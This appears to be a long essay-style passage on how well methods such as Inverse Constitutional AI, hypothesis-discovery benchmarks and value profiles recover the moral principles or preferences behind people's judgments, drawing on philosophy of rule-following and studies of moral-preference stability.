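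Entrenchment would be an odd way to infer the woman's outlook. Moral philosophers have discussed using people as means for centuries, while psychologists introduced the term "personal force" much more recently. Entrenchment would therefore favour "no using" regardless of how she responds to pushing.

Some exceptions that resemble "grue" are plausible. The standard trolley cases have five people on the main track, so "never use a person as a means" and "never use a person as a means unless it saves at least a thousand lives" imply the same judgment in all of them. Some philosophers accept a limit of this kind, so a researcher cannot reject the second principle just because its exception applies only to cases outside the data.

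Saul Kripke's rule-following problem, which he drew from Wittgenstein in 1982, also involves a rule that changes outside the range of past cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* introduces it with a person who has never dealt with numbers above 57. She now adds 68 and 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her earlier sums fit both functions, so her past usage doesn't rule out 5 as the answer.

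Goodman's riddle concerns which conclusion we should draw from the evidence. Kripke's sceptic goes further and argues, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, that no fact about a speaker's behaviour, mental life or social life determines what she means. Few philosophers accept this conclusion about arithmetic, but a milder version is quite plausible for moral principles. If the woman has never thought about sacrificing one person for a thousand, there may be no fact yet about whether her prohibition has a limit, and her answer when someone asks may create the limit instead of revealing it.

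Kripke argued that we can't settle which function she means by pointing out that she was always disposed to answer 125, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry a digit, her dispositions include wrong answers, and we can call them wrong only if we already know which function she means.

### Principles and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a mathematical result with a similar implication in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number for how much she values it. The planner p, which includes all her biases and limitations, turns the reward function into behaviour. Her policy π specifies what she does in every situation, and a planner and a reward function together explain it if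 p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour is compatible with any preferences. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. They call the proof trivial, because one can choose a planner that ignores R and always produces π.

This problem is deeper than the one in the counting argument, where the woman could eliminate every rival by judging all 32 kinds of case. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the woman would do in every situation, and the rivals still remain.

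The same argument applies to moral judgments, with her principle in place of R and her way of getting from the principle to a verdict in place of p. Her five answers have at least three explanations. She may object to personal force and have made no mistakes. She may object to using people, and have misjudged the trapdoor because the lever was so far from the victim. Or she may believe in minimising deaths, and have let revulsion mislead her about the footbridge and the surgeon. Further dilemmas would not settle which explanation is right, because any answer that conflicts with one of them can be treated as another mistake.

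One would hope that simplicity could eliminate far-fetched explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Any pair (p, R) that explains the behaviour contains enough information to work out π, so it can't be much simpler than π itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum:

- The person values nothing, and her planner simply produces π.
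- She values exactly what she does in each situation, and always chooses what she values most.
- She values the opposite of everything she does, and always chooses what she values least.

Each of these explanations consists of π and a few short instructions. A sensible explanation has to include more. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account that treats this as a bias has to include the size of the distortion for each product. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that this information makes the account longer.

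They also show that simplicity cannot separate a person's values from their reverse. For any planner p and reward function R, define −p as the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then −p applied to −R produces the same behaviour as p applied to R, and the two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program. A program describing a woman who values lives and acts sensibly is therefore about as short as one describing a woman who values deaths and always acts against her own values.

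A critic could choose a programming language that makes the sensible explanation the shortest, but only by already knowing which explanation is sensible. The results hold for languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, and Armstrong and Mindermann think this includes every reasonable language.

People nevertheless agree fairly often about what others want and when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which preferences are likely and what behaviour is reasonable, that they did not learn from observation alone. Rawls's conditions for considered judgments work as assumptions of this kind, since they imply that answers a person gave in fear or out of self-interest are more likely to be mistaken. Asking people which of their answers were mistakes is an imperfect substitute for such assumptions,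 because their assessments change with the order of the questions and the framing of the issue. Armstrong and Mindermann name reflective equilibrium as one philosophical approach to finding a person's true reward function, and describe all such approaches as "underdefined and disputed".

Inverse Constitutional AI never treats a recorded choice as a mistake. This is appropriate for predicting what annotators will do, including their mistakes, and all the pairs that explain a person's behaviour predict the same actions. But if the woman's distance from the victim misled her in the trapdoor case, a method designed to match every answer will build that mistake into her principle.

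### Simplicity and plausibility

Simplicity is more useful if we set aside the problem of mistakes and only want a short rule for a set of verdicts. The minimum description length approach adds the length of a rule to the length of a list of its exceptions and selects the rule with the smallest total. Choosing one of the 243 rules in the counting example takes about 8 bits, and identifying one exception among twenty verdicts takes a little over 4. A rule with a single exception therefore takes about 12 bits, plus a little to record that there is one, while listing all twenty verdicts takes 20. This approach can select a simple principle that gets one answer wrong over a complicated one that gets them all right. It would not favor a rule that changed on an arbitrary date, because stating the date makes the rule longer.

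Length doesn't distinguish "no using" from "no personal force", though. Each requires one feature and ignores the other four, so they are equally long in this code. Counting English words wouldn't help much either. "Do not harm by personal force" has six words and "do not use a person as a means" has eight, but applying either requires a definition, and which definition is shorter isn't obvious. Greene and colleagues ended up with a combined principle that is longer than either, so choosing one of the original two because it was shorter would have given the wrong account of their participants' judgments.

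Inverse Constitutional AI's limit on length is even cruder because it restricts the number of principles but not what each contains. A single principle can therefore include a rule and any number of exceptions.

Another reply is to start with a view about which principles people are likely to hold. Bayes' theorem shows how much this can do. For two principles A and B,

odds after the verdicts = odds before × P(verdicts | A) / P(verdicts | B).

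When both principles fit the verdicts perfectly, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose a researcher initially thinks "no using" is three times as likely as "no personal force". After seeing a hundred verdicts that both principles fit, she should still think so.

Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they probably pick up many of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann think people share. When the discoverer reads a few choices, it proposes the sort of principle that people state, and would hardly ever suggest a rule with an arbitrary date in it. This is an advantage because it reduces billions of possible rules to a few dozen candidates before anyone counts votes.

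The same writing may also bias the candidates towards principles that people like to defend. Much of the text about trolleys is by philosophers discussing whether one may use a person as a means. A model that proposes "no using" to the woman may be drawing on that literature more than on her answers. Three models proposing it adds little support, since they have probably learned from much the same text. Greene and colleagues call the doctrine of personal force "normatively ugly", and few people would offer it as their moral principle, but that is a poor reason to doubt that it describes how someone judges.

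This ambiguity affects unusual people more than typical ones. If most people who give a certain set of answers care about keeping promises, a model will reasonably guess that a man who gives the same answers does too. But he may care only about his reputation for keeping promises, and the model will keep its wrong guess until he judges a case in which nobody would find out about a broken promise.

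### Cases on which the candidates disagree

The man's secret promise is a discriminating case, meaning that the candidate principles imply different verdicts on it. A good discriminating case splits the remaining candidates about evenly, so either verdict eliminates about half of them. Three more verdicts might then be enough to narrow eight plausible candidates to one.

In the counting example, suppose the woman's rule is one of the 243 combinations and she has judged one act wrong. The researcher can show her five variations, each changing one feature. Her rule depends on a feature if changing it makes the act permissible, and ignores that feature otherwise. If she makes no mistakes, her six verdicts are enough to identify the rule. A language model could help write the variations and look for cases where two proposed principles imply different verdicts.

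This is the most useful of the three remedies because it adds information about the person, but it only separates candidate principles that somebody has thought of. If the researcher had asked only about the trapdoor, an answer of "permissible" would have seemed to confirm "no personal force". The collision case shows why that conclusion would have been premature. Greene and colleagues found the combined principle because their design crossed personal force with intention, which let them detect an effect that neither feature had alone.

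It is also hard to change only one feature of a story. The trapdoor removes personal force from the footbridge case, but Greene and colleagues suspect people regard dropping the man as an additional intentional harm. This may explain why participants rated it no higher than about 5 out of 9. In earlier studies, people judged the loop case worse than the version with a weight. Greene and colleagues think the wording was responsible, because only the loop version described the victim himself as a "heavy object".

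The more carefully a researcher constructs a case to distinguish between principles, the stranger it tends to become. Greene and colleagues asked participants what they thought would really happen, and those who expected the plan to go worse than the story claimed rated the act as less acceptable. Some of them may have been judging a more realistic case than the one they read. Such cases can therefore produce hesitant or confused judgments, which Rawls would have excluded. They also cannot show whether an answer was a mistake, so they don't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

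Researchers more often test extracted principles on a held-out random sample of the judgments they have already collected, as Sorensen and colleagues do. This is a good way to catch a principle that fits only the cases it came from, such as the one about hot sauce. But a random sample contains the same kinds of case as the rest of the data. If using and pushing occur together throughout the dataset, they also occur together in the held-out sample, and the two principles will get identical scores however large that sample is.

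Suppose that they disagree on a small share d of the cases. Their accuracy can then differ by at most d on average, and a random test set of n cases will contain none of the disagreements with probability

(1 − d)^n.

If d is 2 percent and the test has 40 cases, this probability is about 45 percent. The test would need about 150 cases to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one where the principles disagree, and a single verdict could easily be a mistake.

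The disagreement may be much larger in the cases where someone later wants to use the principle. Bago and colleagues give an example from the ethics of war. Many people think it wrong to bomb civilians to end a war sooner, but acceptable to bomb a weapons factory even though civilians nearby will die. "No using" forbids only the first bombing, while "no personal force" permits both because the pilot's muscles do not generate the force that kills. If all forty held-out cases were about trolleys and footbridges, both principles could have perfect scores, and the woman's view of the bombing would still be unknown.

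## Tests on data built from known principles

Nobody can check which principle the woman in the trolley example really follows, so a high score on her answers can't prove that an extraction method has found it. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing the principles themselves. They label a set of cases according to those principles, give the extraction method only the labelled cases, and compare the principles it produces with the ones they chose. Only this kind of test directly measures whether a method recovers the principles behind the judgments.

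Experimenters can also work out an invented judge's verdict on any case, including kinds missing from the data. Suppose they planted "no using" in a set of dilemmas where using and pushing always occur together. They could add trapdoor cases to the test to find out whether the method had extracted "no personal force" instead.

A recovered principle can be compared with the original by its wording, which can be misleading, or by the verdicts it implies. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) have one language model label texts according to a prompt, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model sees only the labelled texts and tries to reconstruct the prompt. It may pick up vocabulary that hints at the original and write something that sounds right without being able to apply it, so Spangher and colleagues run both prompts on new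 texts and measure how well the labels match.

The labelling model may also fail to follow its prompt. If the prompt asks for concise writing but the model picks out short texts, a rule about length correctly explains the labels, even though nobody intended that rule.

### Cats, ice cream and rude answers

Findeis and colleagues tested Inverse Constitutional AI on three artificial datasets, each with 30 pairs of texts, ten for each of three principles. The first dataset uses "orthogonal" principles, which are meant to be ones that language models neither favour nor oppose. The second uses "aligned" principles, which models already favour. The third reverses every choice in the second, so the preferred answer is the false, useless or rude one. The table gives the percentage of each dataset's choices that the model reproduced, averaged over six runs. For the "Guessed principles" column, the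 model wrote its own principles for each pair without seeing any of the choices.

| Dataset | Planted principles | No constitution | Guessed principles | Extracted constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | cats over dogs, green over blue, lemon over raspberry ice cream | 37.8 | 38.9 | 86.7 |
| Aligned | truthful, helpful and polite answers | 100 | 100 | 92.2 |
| Opposed | the aligned choices reversed | 0 | 0 | 84.4 |

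The aligned set is nearly useless as a test of extraction, because the model made every choice correctly without a constitution and did slightly worse with the extracted one. On the opposed set, the model got every pair wrong without a constitution, and the principles it guessed did not help. With the extracted constitution it reached 84 percent, so the constitution must have contained information from the choices.

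This is weaker evidence that the algorithm recovered three separate principles. The single instruction "pick the worse answer" would also fit the opposed set, and Findeis and colleagues found that inverting the model's own choices reproduced all 30. They suspect that a few contrary principles can push a model into an opposite persona, so that it reverses its preferences even on pairs no principle covers.

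The orthogonal set is better for this purpose, because someone who likes cats could prefer either ice cream. If the model guessed wherever it had no principle, recovering one principle would give 20 correct choices out of 30 on average, and recovering two would give 25. The actual average was 26. In some runs the constitution probably lacked a principle or the model misapplied one, but the score does not show which. Constitutions with five principles did clearly better on this set than constitutions with three, even though there were only three to find. If a three-principle constitution contains a duplicate, it has no room for one of the principles it should include.

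Findeis and colleagues also showed the discoverer five choices at once. Agreement rose to 98 percent on the aligned set but fell to 83 percent on the orthogonal set and 69 percent on the opposed set, with large differences between runs. Each artificial pair was about a single principle, so one pair was enough to suggest it, whereas the switch and footbridge cases have to be read together.

The algorithm extracted its constitutions from the same 30 pairs that it was tested on. A small preference model trained on those pairs scored 100 percent on all three sets, so a perfect score was easy to get. A few short principles can't record 30 separate choices in the same way, but the test doesn't show how well they would work on new pairs. The tests used GPT-3.5-Turbo throughout, which is now several generations old, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but the contrast between the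 datasets is still instructive.

Henneking and Beger took five principles from the original work on Constitutional AI and sampled 150 pairs of replies from Anthropic's harmlessness data. They kept the rejected reply in each pair and had GPT-4o write a new preferred reply by following one of the five principles. They used 100 pairs for extraction and held back 50 for testing. Constitutions from the original algorithm reproduced 92 percent of the test choices, compared with 94 and 93 percent for the two revisions. One pair out of 50 is two percentage points, so the three algorithms effectively tied.

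An unrelated constitution, with principles such as preferring cats to dogs, scored 62.5 percent on the same test. Henneking and Beger think this is because the model tended to avoid harmful replies whatever its instructions were. The extracted constitutions scored 92 percent, so their principles account for only about 30 percentage points of that. Even those 30 points may overstate how well they recovered the five original principles. If GPT-4o's rewrites were generally less harmful, a broad principle such as "choose the less harmful reply" could predict most of the choices without matching any of the five.

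They also had a language model rate, from 1 to 10, how similar each extracted constitution was to the planted one. The original algorithm and the first revision both scored 5.0, and the second revision scored 5.4. The planted constitution scored only 5.8 when compared with itself, and the unrelated one scored 2.2, so on this scale the extracted constitutions were fairly close to the planted one. But a judge that gives two identical texts a 5.8 is a poor measure of similarity, and the 0.4 difference between methods doesn't mean much.

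### Harder rules

Preferring cats to dogs is about as easy as a rule can be. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HypoBench*, make the hidden rules progressively harder. In one task, a language model reads descriptions of college applicants, each labelled as admitted or rejected, and tries to work out the admission rule. In another, it reads tweets and tries to explain how their authors will vote. A decision tree or a weighted sum of features assigns the labels, so the experimenters know the rule exactly. They measure recovery with

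discovery rate = share of true features found × average correctness of the stated relationships.

Suppose admission depends on four features. If a model names three of them and its account of how those three matter scores 0.6 for correctness, its discovery rate is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. GPT-4o assigns the correctness score. In a check on 100 pairs of hypotheses, it agreed with human raters fairly well, though less than the raters agreed with each other.

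Most of the results come from HypoGeniC, a method that keeps a bank of hypotheses and adds new ones when the existing ones fail on difficult examples. When the rule used one feature and there were no added complications, the best of four models, a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, had a discovery rate of 93.8 percent. Its rate fell to 40.0 percent when Liu and colleagues randomly flipped some of the labels, and to 38.3 percent when they added irrelevant features. GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 75.0 percent to 36.2 percent with flipped labels and 41.7 percent with irrelevant features. Discovery rates also fell as the number of relevant features grew.

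The models had no general difficulty with rules that combined two features, such as an A in maths and at least one publication, and two of them did better on these than on rules with one feature. But when the decision tree was four levels deep, the best model scored only 38.8 percent. Moral principles can easily become that complicated. For example, "Do not intentionally harm someone by personal force" combines two features, and adding exceptions for a victim who would have died anyway and for an agent whose own life is at stake brings the total to four.

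Models were much better at identifying which features mattered than at describing how they mattered. Averaged over all difficulty levels, HypoGeniC with GPT-4o-mini found 95 percent of the true features but scored only 0.48 for the relationships. A method with this weakness might identify personal force as a factor in a woman's judgments but miss that it affects them only when the harm is intentional.

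The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably do better. However, o3, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, averaged only 0.52 on a subset of the datasets. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a much larger search, using tables of numbers and categories instead of texts. Its 15 tables each have at least 53 variables and a million rows, and together they contain 351 planted effects. The best system recovered 51 percent of these, and 47 percent of its proposals were correct. In most of its failures, it found a relevant variable but didn't correctly specify the form of the effect or the conditions under which it held.

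Those tables also contain decoys, variables that are correlated with the outcome but don't affect it. The evaluator identifies them by changing a variable in the hidden model and checking whether the outcome changes. An experimenter could test an invented moral judge the same way, by changing only whether the agent touches the victim and checking whether the judgment changes.

### Guessing without the data

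A model may recover a planted principle, such as that colleges prefer applicants with good grades, because it would have guessed it without labelled examples. As a control, Liu and colleagues gave models only a description of the task. At the easiest level, discovery rates without data were above 50 percent for college admissions and shoe sales, but below 20 percent for voting and personality. Across all levels, GPT-4o-mini's average rate was 0.21 without data and 0.46 with HypoGeniC, so nearly half of its apparent success may not have depended on the data.

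Experimenters can also plant principles that nobody would guess. In the opposed dataset, Liu and colleagues reversed their admission rules, so that a student might get in because of an F in maths. Three of the four models could still find the simple reversed rules, but average discovery rates on more complicated ones were below 15 percent. *NewtonBench*, a benchmark for discovering physical laws, alters known laws so that a model can't recite them from memory. Success among the 11 models tested also fell steeply as the systems became more complex, and even the strongest models were very sensitive to noise.

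Researchers can run similar controls on human judgments, even though they don't know the true principle. They could show a model the woman's first four dilemmas without her answers and ask what principle she probably follows. If it proposes "no using", the same proposal made with her answers in view wouldn't show that the model inferred the principle from them. They could also reverse her answers, so that she approves of pushing the man off the footbridge and condemns pulling the switch. A model that still proposed "no using" would be ignoring her answers. Passing both checks would show that her answers influenced the proposed principle, though it could still be the wrong one.

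### How people differ from invented judges

Planted principles are few, experimenters have already put them into words, and the invented judge applies them consistently. Human judgments may have none of these properties, so failure on planted data is more informative than success. A method that can't recover a four-condition rule from a perfectly consistent judge is unlikely to recover one from a person, but recovering a planted preference for cats doesn't show that the method will work with people.

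The principles in the tests of Inverse Constitutional AI never conflict, which matters more than how few there are. No pair sets the principle about cats against the one about lemon ice cream, so the algorithm never has to infer which takes priority. Moral dilemmas are hard largely because principles conflict. The admission rules are closer to moral dilemmas in this respect, since several features can bear on one applicant, and recovery there was much less reliable.

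Some of the standards people use may also be difficult to put into a prompt. Spangher and colleagues tested about 1,200 concepts and used the trend across models of different sizes to estimate how well much stronger models would communicate them. Models could already convey concepts that depend on local patterns, such as a surprise at the end of a joke. Stronger models may manage concepts that depend on the whole text, such as whether a story's invented world is coherent. But for concepts tied to identity and social groups, such as "comic voice", the estimates levelled off. Yet people showed moderate to high agreement on 76 percent of the concepts that models struggled to convey. If a woman's sense of what is cruel or degrading is similarly hard to convey, an extraction method may return the closest principle it can express. Tests with planted principles are unlikely to reveal this problem,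 because experimenters can plant only principles they can state.

Human inconsistency also differs from the noise in these benchmarks. Liu and colleagues flip labels at random, and random errors tend to cancel out with enough data, but people's errors often go in one direction. Experimenters could test for this with an invented judge who follows "no using" but mistakenly approves whenever the agent is far from the victim. Because they would know which labels were mistaken, they could count how often a method included this mistake in the principle it extracted.

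## How well extracted principles predict held-out judgments

A principle's accuracy on held-out judgments means little until we know how well other methods would have predicted the same judgments, and how well any method could. If "no using" predicts the woman's answer in 36 of 40 new trolley dilemmas, its accuracy is 90 percent. But if she answered "wrong" in 34 of the 40, someone who always guessed "wrong" would have scored 85 percent without knowing anything about her views.

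### What a principle has to beat

Always guessing the most common answer can be much harder to beat than tossing a coin, which is right half the time when there are two possible answers. In DICES, a set of toxicity ratings that Sorensen and colleagues use to test value profiles, guessing the most common answer is right 70 percent of the time, even though raters chose among three answers.

A language model given no principles is usually a stronger baseline, because it has learned much about what people tend to think. If it would have predicted 34 of the woman's 40 answers without the principle, "no using" has contributed at most two. Demographic facts are another baseline. If her age, religion and politics predict her answers just as well, nobody needed to study her judgments to make those predictions.

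The most direct way to test an extracted principle is to compare a model's predictions using the principle with its predictions using the person's earlier answers instead. The principle can't contain more information about the person than the answers it was extracted from, though it may be easier for a model to use. If the principle predicts held-out judgments nearly as well as the earlier answers do, it is a good summary of those answers.

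### How consistent people are

People don't always give the same answer when they judge the same case twice, and this limits how well anyone can predict them. Suppose the woman has a stable view of every dilemma but departs from it one time in ten, at random. If she judges a dilemma twice, her answers agree when both express her view or when both depart from it, which happens with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

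Even a principle that captured her view perfectly would miss one answer in ten, so no predictor can be right more than 90 percent of the time in the long run. If she departs from her view with probability e,

- repeat agreement = (1 − e)² + e²
- highest possible accuracy = 1 − e

Predictions of her answers can be more than 82 percent accurate. Her stable view is a better guide to her next answer than her last answer, which may have been a slip.

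The 90 percent limit also assumes that nobody can predict her departures. But if she always misjudges cases in which the victim is far away, a predictor can learn that mistake. Repeating a question won't reveal it, because she will make the same mistake both times, so repetition measures only her random inconsistency.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured how consistently people chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions listed features such as the years of life each patient would gain, their dependents and their time on the waiting list. Participants made 60 choices per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The analysis covered 19 people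 in a first study and 52 in a second.

Boerstler and colleagues define stability as how often a participant gave her more common answer to a repeated question. This estimates the highest possible accuracy in predicting her answers, not how often two of her answers agree. In the second study, stability was at least 99 percent on three comparisons where nearly everyone agreed, and between 86 and 88 percent on three controversial ones. If everyone were equally unstable, 86 percent stability would mean that two answers to the same question agreed only about 76 percent of the time. Of the 52 participants, 5 answered all six comparisons the same way every time.

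Carelessness doesn't seem to explain much of this inconsistency. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2 percent of trials. On the controversial comparisons, they took longer when they departed from their usual answers. Their answers were also less stable when their other choices suggested that they gave the two patients similar priority. People seem to have wavered over close calls, so a single departure rate for all cases is too simple.

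On the three controversial comparisons, always predicting the more popular patient would have matched 63 percent of responses on average, while participants' own stability averaged 87 percent. Knowing an individual's principles could therefore improve predictions by at most 24 percentage points. On the uncontroversial comparisons, it could hardly improve them, because the popular answer already matched over 99 percent of responses.

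A method's score therefore depends heavily on the mix of cases in the test. Suppose 70 of 100 held-out cases are uncontroversial and 30 are controversial. A method that does as well as possible on the uncontroversial cases and guesses at random on the rest will score about 84 percent, while the best possible score is about 95 percent. The 84 percent would look respectable even though the method had learned nothing about the questions people disagree on.

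In a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) used the same task with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants' answers were unstable 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the case, and were least stable when each patient had several advantages over the other. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because someone who completed three sessions saw each repeated case only six times. A person who answered by coin toss all six times would give their more frequent answer about 66 percent of the time on average, and so would look more stable than they were.

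Verdicts on trolley-style dilemmas are about as unstable. Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier work by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in which 8 to 20 percent of participants gave a different answer when asked again whether an agent should sacrifice some people to save others. If these changes were random departures from stable views, the formulas above give a maximum accuracy of about 89 to 96 percent.

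But some of the changes may not be random. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants considered fewer features as the sessions went on, while others varied without any clear direction. Someone who simplifies her method may have worked out what she cares about, or she may just be tired. Either way, a principle extracted from her first session would predict her judgments in the last one poorly, but we would have reason to prefer the later judgments only if she had worked out what she cares about.

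Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's answers in each session, then checked how often two models gave the same prediction across every possible pair of patients. With one kind of model, in the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 80 percent of pairs on average, and models of different people agreed on 73 percent. For comparison, they simulated a judge who applied a fixed list of rules without error. Models fitted to different sessions of that judge's answers agreed on only 89 percent of pairs. If real participants' rules were about as easy to learn, more than half of the disagreement between two models of the same person would have occurred even if that person had been perfectly consistent, because sixty answers weren't enough to identify the person's rule.

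### Choices between chatbot replies

Findeis and colleagues tested Inverse Constitutional AI's predictions on AlpacaEval, where four annotators had judged each pair of replies. They used the majority's choice and broke ties at random, so the constitution had to predict a group's preference rather than one person's. In each of six runs, they extracted a constitution from 65 pairs and tested it on 65 others. They then repeated the experiment with every choice reversed. The table gives the average percentage of test choices that each method predicted correctly.

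| Method | Ordinary choices | Reversed choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without a constitution | 73 | 27 |
| GPT-4o with the extracted constitution | 68 | 66 |
| GPT-4o with principles it wrote without seeing any choices | 69 | 30 |
| GPT-4o without a constitution, answers inverted | 28 | 72 |
| Small preference model trained on the same choices | 69 | 38 |

On ordinary choices, the constitution did not help. GPT-4o scored about four points lower with it than without it, a difference of fewer than three pairs out of 65 that may be due to chance. Part of the loss may also come from the instructions, which told the model to choose at random if no principle applied. A model that obeyed would have replaced some of its own good guesses with random choices. The extracted principles also did no better than principles GPT-4o made up on the spot.

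On reversed choices, the constitution raised accuracy from 27 to 66 percent, so it must have carried information from the choices to new pairs. Little information was needed, though, since inverting the model's own answers did even better (72 percent), as it had on the opposed artificial data.

Findeis and colleagues repeated the reversed experiment with 324 pairs for extraction and 324 for testing. The constitution scored 61 percent, against 34 percent for GPT-4o alone. Inverting GPT-4o's answers would have scored about 66 percent, so five times as much data barely narrowed the gap between the constitution and simple inversion. In another variation, again with 65 pairs, showing the discoverer five choices at once raised the score from 66 to 72 percent, level with simple inversion.

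The small preference model, with about 400 million parameters, is the only baseline in the table that learned from the annotators' choices. It adapted poorly to the reversed data, which isn't surprising with so few examples. Putting the 65 choices directly into GPT-4o's instructions would have been a more informative comparison. Without it, we can't tell how much information was lost when the choices were reduced to a short list of principles.

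Real annotators seldom prefer the worse reply in every case, so most practical uses will fall between the two versions of AlpacaEval. In one such case, Findeis and colleagues extracted constitutions from 100 choices in Anthropic's helpfulness data and 100 in its harmlessness data, then tested each on 1,000 new choices of both kinds. The constitutions beat GPT-4o-mini's unaided judgments on new choices from their own dataset, but did not transfer well to the other. Harmlessness constitutions contained principles against promoting illegal acts, whereas helpfulness constitutions often emphasised tone and engagement. The two sets of annotators had different instructions, so the constitutions could supply information about their preferences that GPT-4o-mini lacked.

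The evidence about individuals is weaker, because the constitutions for the two Chatbot Arena users had no held-out test. One user's constitution reproduced 93 percent of the 12 choices it came from, compared with 83 percent without a constitution. For the user with nine choices, the figures were 94 and 89 percent. The gains were about one choice for the first user and half a choice for the second.

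The constitutions for the two PRISM groups had no held-out test either. For Group A, agreement rose from 58 percent without a constitution to 77 percent with the group's own, and for Group B it rose from 57 to 61 percent. Applying Group A's constitution to Group B's choices lowered agreement to 38 percent, so the two sets of choices clearly differed. But that difference may partly reflect how Findeis and colleagues selected the pairs. They kept only those in which Group A had preferred the chatbot Mistral-7b to a rival, and those in which Group B had rejected Llama-2-7b, so the winning reply in Group A's data was always Mistral's. A principle such as "choose the more concise reply" may just describe how Mistral writes, and would then have scored well even if conciseness had nothing to do with why people chose its replies. A fair test of Group A's constitution would include pairs in which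 the group rejected Mistral's reply.

### Value profiles and the information they keep

Sorensen and colleagues provide much larger held-out tests of descriptions of individuals. They used six datasets. To compare profiles with other facts about a rater, they define the predictive information in a description g as

I(g → Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, g).

X is the item, Y is the rating and H is the average penalty, −log p, on held-out ratings. The first term comes from a decoder, or predicting model, given no information about the rater, and the second from one trained to use g. The description g can be a profile, a list of demographic facts or a sample of the rater's earlier ratings. The result depends on the decoder, so a low value may mean that g contains little information about the rater or that the decoder couldn't use it.

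In the hate-speech data, for example, the average penalty was 0.569 without information about the rater, 0.509 with a profile and 0.489 with up to 32 earlier ratings. The profile thus provided 0.060 units of information and the ratings about 0.079, so the profile preserved about 76 percent of the information in the ratings. The probability the decoder typically gave to the right answer (a geometric mean) rose from about 0.57 to 0.60 with the profile, and to 0.61 with the ratings.

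The next table gives accuracy on the four larger datasets, in percent. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of the three encoders, wrote the profiles.

| Dataset | Most common answer | No information | Demographics | Profile | Earlier ratings | Information preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA (US opinion survey) | 40 | 52 | 61 | 60 | 62 | 74 |
| Hate speech | 55 | 71 | 71 | 75 | 76 | 76 |
| DICES (toxicity) | 70 | 72 | 72 | 76 | 77 | 71 |
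| ValuePrism (moral judgments) | 50 | 59 | none | 77 | 78 | 94 |

In the first three datasets, profiles preserved most of the information in the earlier ratings, but those ratings were only moderately informative. Profiles reduced the average penalty by 10 to 12 percent, and the earlier ratings by 14 to 16 percent. Sorensen and colleagues describe the uncertainty that remains once the decoder has a profile as irreducible random variation. That seems too strong, since a better description or a better decoder might reduce the uncertainty further. Measuring how much of it is random would require asking the same raters the same questions again, as in the kidney studies.

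In the hate-speech and toxicity data, predictions from a profile were better than predictions from four earlier ratings but worse than those from eight. In OpinionQA, they were about as good as those from eight. The encoder had usually read many more than eight ratings to write the profile. The 160 toxicity raters gave about 400 ratings each, and the encoder read half of a person's ratings on average, or around 200. The decoder that used raw ratings got at most 16 in that dataset. The 71 percent figure therefore compares a summary of perhaps 200 ratings with a sample of at most 16, which makes the profiles look better than they are.

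The quality of the profile also depended on the model that wrote it. For the toxicity data, predictions were worse with profiles from two smaller Gemma models than with no information about the person.

Profiles predicted judgments better than demographics did in every dataset that recorded demographics, except OpinionQA. OpinionQA's questions were largely political, and its raters had stated their party and ideology. Ideology alone raised accuracy from 52 to 59 percent. Profiles and demographics also complemented each other in OpinionQA, and together they predicted answers as well as 32 earlier answers did. For hate speech and toxicity, demographics barely improved predictions, so a researcher who relied on them would have concluded that raters' disagreements were mostly unpredictable.

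Sorensen and colleagues' only dataset of chatbot preferences, about 8,000 choices by 1,400 people drawn from PRISM, gave much less reliable results. Accuracy was 57 percent with no information, 60 percent with a profile and 58 percent with earlier choices. The margins of error for no information and for profiles narrowly avoided overlapping, while the margin for earlier choices overlapped with both. By their formula, the profiles preserved 220 percent of the information in the choices, which shows only how noisy the estimates were. The other small dataset, of opinions in the UK, also had too few ratings for reliable estimates.

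Sorting people into a few types sometimes worked as well as describing them individually. For toxicity, assigning each rater to one of two stock profiles preserved 60 percent of the information in the ratings. Eight stock profiles preserved 93 percent, compared with 71 percent for individual profiles. In OpinionQA, the two methods performed about equally, with eight stock profiles preserving 77 percent and individual profiles 74 percent. The main difference is that the algorithm chose each person's stock profile by testing which one best predicted some of their ratings, whereas nobody tested an individual profile before using it. This fits the earlier evidence from Inverse Constitutional AI, where checking candidates against the choices mattered more than any other step.

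The types also make some sense. In OpinionQA, one cluster consisted mostly of people who called themselves liberal and another almost entirely of people who called themselves conservative, although the algorithm never saw those labels. The toxicity clusters did not correspond to any demographic category. When there were two, one contained people who tolerated offensive language and the other contained people who reacted strongly to it. The approach worked less well for hate speech, where eight stock profiles preserved 46 percent of the information and individual profiles preserved 76 percent. Some disagreements apparently have too many dimensions for a few types to capture.

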